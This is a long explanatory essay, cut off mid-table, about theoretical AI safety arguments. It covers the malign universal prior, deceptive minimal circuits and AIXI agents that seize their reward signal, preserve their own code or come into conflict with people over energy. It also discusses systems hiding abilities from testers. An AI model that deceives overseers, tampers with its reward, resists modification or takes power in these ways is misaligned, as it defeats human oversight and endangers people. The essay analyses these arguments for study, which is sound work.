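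*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a forum post, argues that another program would beat the manipulators. The agents have an advantage because they concentrate on data that matter to decision-makers. A program could do that directly, by taking the universal prior and keeping only data of this kind. It would need no agents, so nothing in it would later produce a false prediction on purpose. In the comments, the critic guessed how many bits each step takes:

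| | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program hasn't begun to print before they are ready | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control what it prints | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to print something false later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the manipulators | 96 | |
| The direct program, without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

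The best guesses differ by 66 bits, which would give the direct program about 7 × 10^19 times as much weight. The critic later lowered the guess of 40 bits to 25, which reduces the difference to 51 bits.

Christiano replied that if a program can search many universes for important predictors, an even shorter program can probably search those universes for a conspicuous pattern, and agents who wanted to influence the prior could create that pattern on purpose. He also noted that the last two guesses for the manipulators add up to 20 bits, which means that only one civilisation in a million makes the attempt. He found this surprisingly low, but not indefensible.

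The numbers are based on intuitions about what is simple, because nobody in this exchange wrote out either program on a particular machine. Each bit of program length doubles or halves the ratio of the weights, so moderate disagreements about length lead to opposite conclusions.

### Whether the inhabitants could control what their program prints

The critic mainly objects to the sixth premise. The inhabitants of a simulated universe can't see what the program prints, because printing has no effect on the simulation. For every program that prints 1 under some condition, an equally short one prints 0 under the same condition. Suppose the inhabitants know everything about their program except its 80 output instructions, each of which might print 1, print 0 or do nothing. There are 3^80 possibilities, or about 10^38, and no experiment inside the universe could eliminate any of them.

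Christiano accepts that the inhabitants can't know which program contains them, but thinks they don't need to. The same beings appear in many programs, which share a universe and differ in what they read from it. The inhabitants write the data in one place and hope that some of these programs read from it. If a program reads every 1 as a 0, its output doesn't match our data and it is eliminated, like "Zeros" in the hand-worked example. That program doesn't help the manipulators, but it doesn't harm the programs that read the message correctly. Honest programs lose half their weight too, because a program might also read our own camera's bits backwards.

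The inhabitants could also write the same message in many places. Christiano suggests beams of unprecedented energy, patterns made of star-sized clumps of matter, or a quadrillion cameras. He thinks a short program is far more likely to read one of these than to read a camera whose makers never considered which programs might read it. That seems right if the inhabitants know the laws of their universe and have enormous resources, but the plan then takes more resources, which makes the fifth premise less plausible.

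He answers the objection about resources by arguing that a small chance of acting is enough. A civilisation with a 1% chance of making the attempt loses only about 7 bits of weight. If the manipulators were certain to act and had 1,000 times the weight of the honest program, they would hold 99.9% of the total. With a 50% chance of acting, the ratio would fall to 500 and they would still hold 99.8%.

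In 2018 a forum user called X4vier gave several arguments against Christiano's claim and described them as weak. One was that it is unnatural for a program to read from a place that agents control, because most simple ways of reading a universe begin at the first moment, long before anyone lives there. Christiano answered that the honest program has the same difficulty, because our camera didn't exist at the beginning of the universe either. Xu adds that a large starting time, such as 10^30, can have a short description.

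X4vier also doubted that the attempt would be worth the computation. The agents would have to simulate many universes, find the important predictors and prepare suitable data, when they could use the same resources for things they value in their own universe. Christiano replied that they need to make these calculations only once and can then write the result in many places. He conceded that they might need to reproduce our history exactly to match our data, which could take a great deal of computation. If so, the universal prior might not be malign after conditioning on real data.

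X4vier also argued that agents with opposing goals would compete, leaving each with very little influence. But competition has this effect only if manipulators already hold much of the weight. If they don't, the first to try would face little competition. Xu suggests that a hundred equally influential civilisations could each try with a probability of 1%, so that they rarely compete and each gets a fair share on average.

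The link between the agents' choices and our predictions is less certain. Christiano has in mind a system that reasons about the universal prior in the abstract, without running every program, so it thinks about the agents but doesn't simulate them. The agents have a reason to act only if the system's conclusions depend on what they would actually do. Christiano expects many people to disagree with him here, and says that if no agents reason in this way, "the whole argument breaks down."

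### Reasoning about a prior that nobody can compute

In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist objected to the fourth premise. The agents live inside a program and can compute only what a program can. The universal prior isn't computable, so they can't compute it or simulate anyone who uses it.

The agents could simulate someone who uses a computable substitute for Solomonoff induction. But people who design a predictor for practical use will probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe, including the parts irrelevant to the prediction, is extremely slow. In nostalgebraist's view, the agents can't reason about the universal prior well enough to benefit from their influence over it, and they have no influence over the practical predictors they can reason about.

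The agents face a further difficulty if the predictor they simulate considers the program they live in. Their simulation then contains a copy of themselves, which runs more slowly than they do because they also have to simulate everything around it. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the predictor reads their message, that moment is in their own past.

One commenter answered that people often influence a process they can't reproduce. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how ministers decide whom to trust without reproducing the whole government. The agents would likewise need only a rough idea of which predictors matter and what data they receive.

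Time-bounded induction, which considers only programs within fixed limits on length and running time, also removes the contradiction. It is computable, so someone in a simulated universe can use it, and if the limits are high enough, the programs it considers can include ones that simulate universes. But the predictor has to run all of these programs, and the agents live inside only one of them. If it considers programs of up to 100 bits, running the predictor they want to deceive would take about 10^30 times as long as the agents have, so they have to rely on shortcuts, as the adviser does.

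No one knows how good those shortcuts could be. nostalgebraist argues that we can't assume a small error has a small effect, because the predictor's model contains the agents and the agents' model contains the predictor. nostalgebraist compares this to air flowing around a wing, where a calculation that leaves out the very thin layer of slow air next to the surface gets the forces badly wrong. This objection weakens the manipulation argument as applied to exact Solomonoff induction but doesn't refute it, since the agents don't need the predictor's exact probabilities to copy what a camera records.

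### The predictor's place in the world

Cole Wyeth, who had argued against Christiano's claim, partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He had thought that Solomonoff induction reasons correctly, so if it gives a high probability to being inside someone's simulation, we should too, and nobody has manipulated anything.

He now thinks that Solomonoff induction makes a mistake which the agents could exploit. Its hypotheses describe where a stream of bits comes from, but they don't include the fact that the bits go to a predictor. The bits could just as well describe the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. We know that our observations reach someone who is reasoning about them, so we can ignore stars and dust clouds from the start. A program without manipulators needs extra bits to specify that restriction. The manipulators' program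 needs few of those bits, because manipulators are interested only in decision-makers.

Wyeth calls the predictor's world Predictoria and the manipulators' world Adversaria. In an earlier exchange, Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, had supposed that both worlds have the same laws of physics and differ only in their starting conditions. If K(a|b) is the length of the shortest program for a that can read b, the lengths to compare are

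real Predictoria: K(laws) + K(Predictoria's start | laws) + K(pointer to the planet)

simulated Predictoria: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's start | laws) + K(pointer to the simulation)

where a pointer is the part of the program that says which place to read from. Wei Dai imagines that Adversaria builds a trillion physical copies of Predictoria, with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. If pointing to any one copy takes about as many bits as pointing to the real planet, the copies together have about a trillion times its weight. Adversaria can also stop each copy after interfering and start a new one from the latest state of Predictoria, so it never runs out of copies that match the data.

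The calculation assumes that worlds like Adversaria don't have much less weight in total than worlds like Predictoria. According to Wyeth, this requires Adversaria to have simple laws and to develop intelligent life fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time might take many bits. Its inhabitants need a lot of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes, though Wyeth thinks this wish may be a philosophical error. They may also have to coordinate with other manipulators. Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, and its predictor has to be able to reason about Adversaria.

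Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. He compares the argument to one for the existence of God, in which a thinking being finds its own existence so unlikely that it infers a creator who cares about thinking beings. Solomonoff induction could give such reasoning more weight than we do, because it would assign a low prior probability to running inside a robot.

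David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) claims that Christiano's argument depends little on Solomonoff induction, and that a more general argument can replace it. As Wei Dai's trillion copies suggest, any reasoner who believes that advanced civilisations create many copies of its situation has reason to think it is probably in one of them, whether or not its prior depends on program length. If so, changing the formula for the prior wouldn't be enough to remove the problem. It would also be harder to call the conclusion a defect of the universal prior, since a careful person with the same beliefs would reach it too. Wyeth's point about the predictor's place in the world concerns something specific to Solomonoff induction, and it remains even if Matolcsi is right about the rest.

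### How often the manipulation could succeed

The regret bound limits any manipulation, because the honest program is one of the hypotheses. If that program is 700 bits long, as in the invented example, Solomonoff induction's total log loss is at most 700 bits. However many civilisations take part, manipulators can therefore push the probability of the true next bit to one half or lower no more than 700 times, and to 1% or lower no more than 105 times.

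But the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur, and one wrong prediction could be enough if an important enough decision depends on it. The bound also covers only predictions that someone later compares with the facts. A person choosing between two plans may ask what would happen under each but carry out only one, so nobody would find out if the prediction for the rejected plan was false.

Wyeth gives a reason to expect the danger to fade with time. He assumes that manipulators interfere at moments with short descriptions, and a counting argument shows that such moments become rare. There are fewer than 2^20 programs shorter than 20 bits, so at most about a million of the first billion steps, or 0.1%, can have descriptions that short. If such moments keep passing without interference, the predictor will gradually come to assign a low probability to future interference. Wyeth admits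 that this could take many years.

In 2022 Charlie Steiner accepted that the prior is malign but said this was "not a big deal". The practical case for that view is strong for exact Solomonoff induction, because nobody will ever run it. Agents who understood this would also have less reason to try to influence it. Whether anything similar could happen in a predictor that someone could build is a separate question.

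### Time-bounded induction and speed priors

A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed time-bounded induction instead, because it keeps the regret bound for every program within its limits. Another commenter replied that the time limit would usually exclude simulations of our universe. The limit would then also exclude the honest program as Christiano describes it, leaving only shortcuts that predict the data without simulating everything.

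The same limit excludes simulated civilisations. Lloyd estimated that the observable universe has performed up to 10^120 operations in its history, so a program with 10^18 steps could simulate only a tiny part of such a history. The limit on program length matters too. If Xu's guess of 128 bits is right, a list that includes the manipulators' program has about 2^128, or 3 × 10^38, entries. Running each for a single step would take almost a trillion times as many operations as the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, so a predictor that tries programs one by one could not feasibly reach the hypothesis that Christiano fears.

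The argument might still apply to a short program that is itself a learner with goals and doesn't need to simulate a universe in which it evolves. The second commenter argued that in a moderately complicated world, many learning methods have shorter descriptions than the world itself. Such a learner could make good predictions and wait for a chance to deceive. The first commenter pointed to the regret bound, but that bound alone can't exclude this. The second replied that a learner with goals can wait as long as it likes, and added that they might pay $400 for a post showing that the bounds rule this out.

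Speed priors give less weight to slow programs. Suppose, again with invented lengths, that an honest shortcut is 800 bits long and runs for 10^12 steps, while the manipulators' program is 500 bits long and runs for 10^120 steps. The table gives minus the base-2 logarithm of each program's weight, so lower numbers mean more weight.

| | Honest shortcut | Manipulators' program | More weight by a factor of |
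|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 800 | 500 | 2^300 (manipulators) |
| Filan and colleagues' speed prior | 840 | 899 | 2^59 (honest) |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 1,640 | 1,399 | 2^241 (manipulators) |

Even 10^120 steps add only 399 bits to a program's penalty. Schmidhuber's version counts length twice, which outweighs the penalty for running time in this example. A speed prior therefore hurts the manipulators, but whether it stops them depends on the lengths of the programs.

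Penalties on time help for a more general reason. Manipulators have to calculate the right prediction before they can decide whether to print it, so their program can't be faster than that calculation. They have an advantage in speed only if they discover a method that is faster than any honest program on the predictor's list.

### Searches that return a single program

Levin search stops at the first program whose answer passes the check, so a manipulator gains nothing from holding a large share of the weight. It has to pass the check before any honest solver does. If the problem is to factor a number, the check accepts only correct factors, so a program with other goals could at most choose which correct answer to give.

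The situation is different if people keep the program and use it on new inputs. Schmidhuber's search for network weights, for example, checked each candidate on only three examples. A program with other goals could do what its users want on those examples, pass the check, and behave differently later.

In a 2019 post called *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asked whether this can happen when the search returns the smallest possible solution. LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, *Malign Prior Arguments*, includes it as a variation on Christiano's argument. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of elementary operations, called gates. Each gate runs only once, so a small circuit does too little computation to simulate the history of a universe. A circuit is deceptive if it performs its task well only because good performance helps it reach some other goal.

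Minimal circuits might be safe because a deceptive circuit seems to contain unnecessary parts. It has to work out how to do the task, and it also needs gates that represent its own goal and its reasons for cooperating. Removing those gates should leave a smaller circuit that still does the task.

This works only if the circuit has a separate part that does the task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the smallest solutions all use a general planner of 1,000 gates, which does nothing without a goal. Describing the intended goal takes 200 gates. Describing a simpler goal takes 20, and the planner needs another 50 to work out that doing the task serves this goal. The deceptive circuit then has 1,070 gates, compared with 1,200 for the honest one. If we remove the simpler goal from the deceptive circuit, the planner has no goal and no longer does the task.

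Small size therefore doesn't guarantee that a circuit is honest. Whether it is honest on a particular task depends on whether a general planner is the most compact way to do the task, and on whether the intended goal takes more gates to describe than some other goal that leads to the same behaviour on the examples. For the tasks that program searches have solved so far, a planner would be far too large.

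### Which premises remain untested

LessWrong last edited its list in February 2026. It names ten posts from 2018 to 2025, of which Wyeth's is the most recent.

The first premise has the best support. The Game of Life produces varied behaviour from rules that take only a few bytes, and self-copying patterns exist in a variant of it. Our universe supports the second premise by showing that life and intelligence can develop, but nobody knows how short a program for the universe would be, and no experiment has produced intelligent life from a short program.

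No experiment has tested the other four premises. We have never observed a civilisation that reasoned about the universal prior and tried to influence it, or one that knew the laws of its universe completely. Premises three to five describe what such a civilisation would believe and want, and their estimates come from introspection about what our descendants might do.

The sixth premise is partly about program lengths, so researchers could investigate it on a small scale. They could fix a universal machine, choose a simple simulated world, and compare how many bits it takes to read out an arbitrary object with how many it takes to read out one deliberately made conspicuous. Existing experiments with random programs didn't do this, because their programs had far too little memory and time to contain inhabitants.

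## Arguments about agents that act on universal predictions

The manipulators in Christiano's argument can affect our world only through people who rely on the forecasts. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, predicts the results of each possible action and acts on those predictions itself.

### How AIXI chooses

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that read the actions and print the percepts. After a history h, AIXI keeps the programs that would have printed the percepts in h and weights each by 2^(−length). P(e | h, a) is the share of this weight on programs that print the percept e next if AIXI takes action a. The value of the action is

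V(h, a) = the sum over all percepts e of P(e | h, a) × [r(e) + the highest V(h′, a′) over all next actions a′]

where r(e) is the reward in e, and h′ is the history extended by a and e. AIXI takes the action with the highest value. The formula contains the value one step later, so AIXI in effect works backwards from the last step it cares about.

Suppose two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12, so they have 80% and 20% of the weight. Under both, the action "left" always gives a reward of 0.5. "Right" always gives 0 under the first program and 1 under the second. With two moves remaining, going left twice gives a total reward of 1. Going right first gives 0.8 on average, because AIXI learns which program is true but has only one move left to use that knowledge. With ten moves remaining, always going left gives 5, while trying right and then choosing the better action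 gives 5.6 on average. AIXI therefore explores when enough moves remain for the information to increase its expected total reward.

AIXItl replaces the sum over environments with a comparison between programs. It first searches proofs up to a fixed length for programs proven never to overstate their expected reward. Before each action, it runs every such program of up to l bits for up to t computation steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

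As with time-bounded induction, each bit added to l doubles the computation. MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent that learned Pacman on a workstation, avoided this doubling by considering only context trees.

### Taking control of the reward

AIXI maximises the reward signal it receives, whatever its designers meant the signal to measure. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study what happens if such an agent can edit its own inputs. They imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that programs the box to change the next percept.

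An agent that maximises reward can program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get perfect reward in a world without the box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

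P > 1/(2 − r)

For an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 67%. For one that already expects 0.9, it is 91%.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to find the box, and that nothing in the world interferes with the program it puts there. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", because not all of them have rigorous proofs. But the conclusion follows almost directly from AIXI's formula, which contains no term for anything except the reward the agent receives.

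They also consider agents with other aims. An agent that wants its observations to match a goal uses the box to produce matching observations. An agent that wants to gain knowledge mostly avoids the box, because inputs it writes itself don't help it rule out hypotheses about the world. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may therefore be the best basis for general AI. However, seeking knowledge gives the agent no reason to do what its designers want.

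Bill Hibbard proposes a different remedy in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. The agent would compute its utility from its model of the world instead of directly from its inputs. A person can refuse to have their brain's pleasure centre stimulated because they care about their health and relationships, and such an agent could refuse the delusion box for a similar reason. This requires an accurate model. Hibbard replies that an agent without one has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair reply about accuracy, but designers would still have to specify what they want in terms of a model that the agent has learned.

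#### From a false reward to a conflict with people

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the argument in 2022, in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. In their main example, a box displays a number that measures how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number in front of the camera. The agent can test them by holding up a piece of paper with a 1 on it. The argument has six premises:

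1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses, so it considers both.
2. It plans rationally and understands when learning is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Testing the difference costs little under either hypothesis.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
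6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent would take control of its reward. Under the last two, this would lead to conflict, because people would try to restore the original arrangement and the agent could always use more energy to make its reward slightly more secure. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

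AIXI meets the first two premises by definition. The third depends on the choice of machine, but a moderate preference for the intended hypothesis wouldn't be enough to prevent the test. Suppose the program for the camera hypothesis is ten bits longer, giving it a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If covering the camera would raise the reward from 0.5 to 1 for each of a million moves, the expected gain is about 490, while the test loses at most one move's reward. The test could lose far more if people might respond by giving a reward of 0 for a long time, so designers have most influence over the fourth premise.

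Premises five and six are less certain. They are claims about what is physically possible and how well people could defend themselves, and no theorem about AIXI supports them. An agent might be able to cover a camera but not seize a power station.

Defenders of AIXI argue that designers could teach it not to tamper with its reward signal by giving it very low rewards whenever it tries, much as adults teach children to avoid danger. This could work while the designers control the signal and AIXI hasn't found a safe way around them, but it would be hard to maintain for long because one successful attempt would end their control.

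*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* instead proposes limiting what the agent can gain. Its agent, BoMAI, works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the reward within the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so power over the outside world would come too late to raise the reward. The design removes the long future that made tampering so rewarding in the example above, but it gives up long-term planning, and BoMAI needs too much computation to run.

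### An agent outside its own world

AIXI's hypotheses describe how the world responds to its actions, but not the calculation that chooses those actions. AIXI can't be one of its own hypotheses, because they are programs and it is uncomputable. AIXItl is computable, but it searches only programs of length at most l, and its own program is longer than that, so it is excluded too.

Critics conclude that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. AIXI can predict how the falling anvil will look, but the critics think it would expect further observations and rewards after the computer is destroyed. Every program that fits its history has printed percepts so far, and a program that stops at the moment of impact seems to need extra bits to specify when to stop.

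One reply is that AIXI doesn't need the concept of death. Its formula would rate a black screen with a reward of 0 forever as just as bad, and some program predicts exactly that. The mathematics also allows environments whose percepts may stop, where the probabilities of the next percept can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the missing probability can represent the agent's chance of dying.

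This shows that AIXI can represent its own destruction, but the critics mainly question how much probability it would assign to it. Suppose its best hypothesis is a program that simulates the laws of physics and reads percepts from the computer's input wires. After an anvil crushed the computer, the program would still read from where the wires used to be, and no earlier percept would have tested how it converts scrap metal into a reward. AIXI could learn part of the answer from milder damage. If covering the camera darkens the picture and loosening a cable removes the reward, short programs that explain both might also predict the effects of being crushed.

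Defenders add that people can't know about a danger without some evidence of it either, and that low rewards could steer AIXI away from anvils. Both points are reasonable, but they apply best to dangers that give a warning the agent survives. A person who has never been hit by a train can learn from seeing what happens to others. To do the same, AIXI would have to learn that its percepts depend on its computer just as another robot's behaviour depends on that robot's computer.

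Changes to the planning process raise a similar problem. AIXI evaluates actions on the assumption that it will choose the best action at every later step. If a fault makes the robot do nothing from step 718 onwards, AIXI can represent this as a world that ignores its actions from then on. But if a change makes AIXItl a better planner, for example by doubling t, it has no direct way to value the improvement, because its hypotheses don't describe AIXItl itself.

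The missing self-model also affects the argument about reward. Ring and Orseau consider a second set of agents, whose code is part of the world and can be changed by it. In a special case, an optimal reward-maximising agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The box provides full reward as long as the agent keeps using it, so the only remaining threat is a change to the agent itself. An agent that can't foresee its own destruction might damage itself, but it would also have less reason to resist being switched off. Giving AIXI a better self-model without changing its goal could therefore make it more dangerous.

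### Including the agent in the prediction

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, replace AIXI's environments with "universes", which contain the agent and everything around it. Their agent predicts both its percepts and its own future actions, and updates its beliefs after each. If it finds that it tends to cooperate, it can treat this as evidence about other agents built in the same way.

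The prisoner's dilemma shows how this changes decisions. Suppose two agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other agent gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so defecting is the standard choice in game theory. But suppose an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability p, which is 1 if the other is an exact copy. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

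This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory because the agent treats its action as evidence about the world, including parts the action doesn't affect. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only its action's effects, so it defects against a copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is rational for agents that are part of the world they predict, but philosophers still dispute this.

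An agent predicting another agent may have to predict that agent's predictions of it, and so on without end. The standard guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions converge on the truth requires the true universe to be among its hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth. AIXI considers only universes that a program can simulate, which excludes any universe containing another AIXI. To address this problem, Meulemans and colleagues widen the set of hypotheses with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle may answer at random.

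With this addition, they prove that their universal agents satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, so the agents' predictions of themselves and of one another are consistent. They also prove that these agents come close to a state where each one's behaviour is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Finally, they prove that under the universal prior, an agent's behaviour and its environment are always connected to some degree, because one piece of code can describe several similar agents.

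This is an advance on the problem of a missing self, at least for ideal agents that nobody can run. It helps less with the anvil problem, because convergence concerns the percepts and actions that actually occur and so doesn't guarantee a good prediction about a fatal action the agent has never tried. The agents also still choose actions by expected reward, so self-prediction alone gives them no reason not to tamper with the reward signal.

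### A prior that prevents exploration

For Solomonoff induction, changing the universal machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total loss. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. For any computable policy, such as "always go left", they construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as it is expected to earn more than a small amount ε.

The construction adds a threatening environment to an ordinary universal mixture. In this environment, percepts follow the mixture's predictions while the agent obeys the policy, but after one disobedient action the reward is 0 forever. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the original mixture by ε/2. If ε is 0.01, the threatening environment has 99% of the weight. Obeying never changes this share, because both parts predict the same percepts. Disobeying earns an expected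 reward of less than 0.01 per step on average, so AIXI keeps obeying and never finds out that the threat is empty.

The same mixture still predicts almost as well as before. It gives every sequence of percepts at least 1/200 of its original probability, so its log loss rises by at most 7.6 bits. Rathmanner and Hutter's proposal to accept only machines with short interpreters on a reference machine doesn't exclude the dogmatic machine either, because Leike and Hutter calculate that translating between it and the good machine takes few bits in both directions if the policy is simple.

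Nobody is likely to choose a prior with a 99% threat by accident, but a much weaker threat can be enough to stop AIXI from trying right. In the earlier example with ten moves remaining, going left was worth 5 and trying right was worth 5.6. If AIXI believes there is an 11% chance that going right ends all reward, it never tries right. Even with unlimited moves, a 17% threat is enough.

Another of their priors makes AIXI indifferent between actions. For an AIXI with a fixed lifetime of m steps, they define a machine that scrambles the actions with the first m bits of each program. All scramblings are equally likely, so every sequence of actions has the same expected reward, and AIXI might do anything. This machine is less natural, because all its programs are longer than m bits.

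These results weaken Hutter's view of AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent. He and Shane Legg measure an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same prior as the test. If it uses a dogmatic prior instead, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. An agent that does nothing can get almost the highest score if the test uses a suitable prior. Leike and Hutter also show that every policy is Pareto optimal, as AIXI is, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This is because for any policy and any rival that acts differently, there is an environment that gives the policy high reward and the rival low reward.

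The usual remedy is to add exploration. An agent called BayesExp explores enough for its average performance to approach the best possible from its current situation, whichever machine it uses. But it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and falling into an inescapable trap can count as success by this standard, because every policy does equally well there. AIXI's tendency not to explore may make it safer, since its designers could keep it away from actions they fear, but it could also keep AIXI in a harmful routine.

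### Predictors that only give forecasts

A predictor that only outputs probabilities and chooses no actions has no reward signal to seize. Solomonoff induction's calculation doesn't depend on what people will do with the answer. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, however, uses the delusion box because it chooses actions that will make its inputs easier to predict. The arguments about taking over the reward, competing for energy and the anvil problem therefore apply only to systems with both a goal and the power to act. The concern about a malign prior applies even to a predictor with neither, since the goals belong to the agents inside its hypotheses.

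The missing self-model does affect a predictor whose forecasts change what happens. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause depositors to withdraw their money, and a forecast of a shortage can lead a government to prevent it. If people always prevented the outcome to which the predictor assigned the higher probability, they would be carrying out Putnam's construction against it. A predictor in that position needs to account for the effects of its own forecasts, which Solomonoff induction doesn't do.

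Like manipulators, a bad prior can do harm through forecasts that lead people to reject plans. If a predictor with a dogmatic prior forecasts disaster for an untried economic policy, a government that always follows the forecast will never try the policy, so it will never get the data needed to correct the forecast. The predictor has no goal, but the government supplies one, and together they explore as little as AIXI does.

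## The dispute over whether building a small version is dangerous

Nobody can run AIXI to find out whether it would tamper with its reward or damage its own computer, but smaller related programs can be run. In May 2008 Will Pearson, a reader of Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, proposed an experiment with them. He suggested changing OOPS to follow Occam's razor, or writing a version of AIXItl, and giving the program a picture of a bent blade of grass or three frames of a falling ball. If the program's hypotheses included general relativity, Yudkowsky's reasoning implied that it should come out as the most probable. Pearson saw no reason why the exact, uncomputable method should do better on this test than a limited one.

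He did not expect the program to produce anything like modern physics. He promised to run the test on any AI he built and, if one produced a hypothesis like general relativity, to stop work until someone had solved what Yudkowsky called the friendliness problem, the problem of giving an AI goals that are safe for people. Pearson thought the test itself would be safe unless the program could also work out his psychology from the pictures.

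One commenter replied to him that if an AI is capable enough to play this game, either its makers have already solved friendliness or "humans are dead flesh walking". A second commenter agreed that the test wasn't safe.

Pearson answered that he hadn't meant a full AI. He wanted to see how powerful limited versions of Solomonoff induction were, since Yudkowsky had presented the exact version as the most efficient possible use of information. He asked whether, if even that counted as "playing with dynamite", Yudkowsky had told people to stop working on Levin search and other universal searchers. Nobody answered his question in the 176 comments under the story.

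### What a pass or a failure would show

Let p be the probability that the system passes the test, q the probability that a system able to pass goes on to cause a disaster, and L the size of the disaster. The expected harm from building the system is then

p × q × L

The reply to Pearson was that q is close to 1 unless someone has made the AI's goals safe. It included no estimate of p, and the experiment is dangerous only if p is large enough to matter. With eight billion lives at stake and q equal to 1, a p of one in a billion means an expected loss of eight lives, so p has to be very small before we can ignore it.

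For plain Levin search, p seems to be that small. Three frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels contain about 2.8 million pixels, so a program needs at least 2.8 million steps to print them. With as much computation as the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, Levin search could run programs for that many steps only if they were no longer than about 67 bits, or 13 instructions on a machine with 32 different instructions. A compact ray tracer takes about 512 bits, even without a law of gravity. The search is deterministic, so p here represents our uncertainty about whether 13 instructions could describe a camera, a scene and a law of motion.

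The claim about q fits AIXItl better than OOPS. AIXItl chooses actions to maximise its reward, so a version that could infer physics from a few pictures could use that ability to get more reward. OOPS has no goal beyond returning a program that passes a check. That program could in principle be a planner with goals of its own, but 13 instructions are unlikely to be enough for one.

The danger would also come from building the system rather than testing it, because an AI that can infer physics from three frames has that ability even if nobody tests it. A test could even help if it warned the builders in time, as Pearson intended. The reply to him assumed the warning would come too late.

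A failure would waste only computing time, as long as nobody took it as proof of safety. Later commenters on *That Alien Message* suggested ways a capable system might fail. Chalybs_Levitas asked what would happen if the AI left out general relativity because it had found a flaw in the theory. Baughn thought there probably is a flaw, since the theory fits badly with quantum mechanics. Another commenter answered that the builders would then underestimate the AI and might release it, and that a clever enough AI would lie anyway. Rob Lucas replied that a better theory would have to agree with general relativity wherever experiments have confirmed it, so people should be able to recognise it. If the output was too hard to understand, they would have learned nothing from the test.

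A failure is weak evidence that the system lacks the ability, even if the system isn't lying. An honest system might rank general relativity below Newton's theory, as Yudkowsky himself allowed. Suppose the builders think there is a 1% chance that their system has the ability, and that a system with the ability would reveal it half the time. A failure then lowers their estimate to about 0.5%. If such a system would always hide its ability, a failure leaves the estimate at 1%.

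A pass could also mislead if the system had learned the theory from physics textbooks. A fair test would need a system with no exposure to modern physics.

gjm, who worked out the number format in the first alien-message puzzle, doubts that any small version could be both feasible and useful. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), gjm considers limiting the length of the programs. Unless the limit is so low that the method does nothing useful, gjm argues, it would still need too much computation even if we turned the whole observable universe into a computer and ran it for the universe's lifetime so far.

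NunoSempere disagreed and gave as a counterexample the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of whole-number sequences. A visitor types in a few numbers and gets back the known sequences that contain them. It can be regarded as an abridged form of Solomonoff induction, and mathematicians find it useful. The example is fair, but people collected those sequences one at a time, and the encyclopedia doesn't search for new rules. It suggests that a small version can be useful without being dangerous, provided people have done the searching beforehand.

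### Running a harmful program by accident

A search could do harm without passing Pearson's test. Levin search runs every program it can reach, and one of them might be harmful even if it doesn't solve the problem. Alex Altair discussed dangers of this kind in *Computation Hazards*, a 2012 LessWrong post.

How serious this is depends on which programs a search runs and for how long. The table assumes a total of 5 × 10^26 steps, based on the same training run as before, and leaves out the small constant factor.

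| Length of program | Number of programs, at most | Steps for each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10^6 | 5 × 10^20 |
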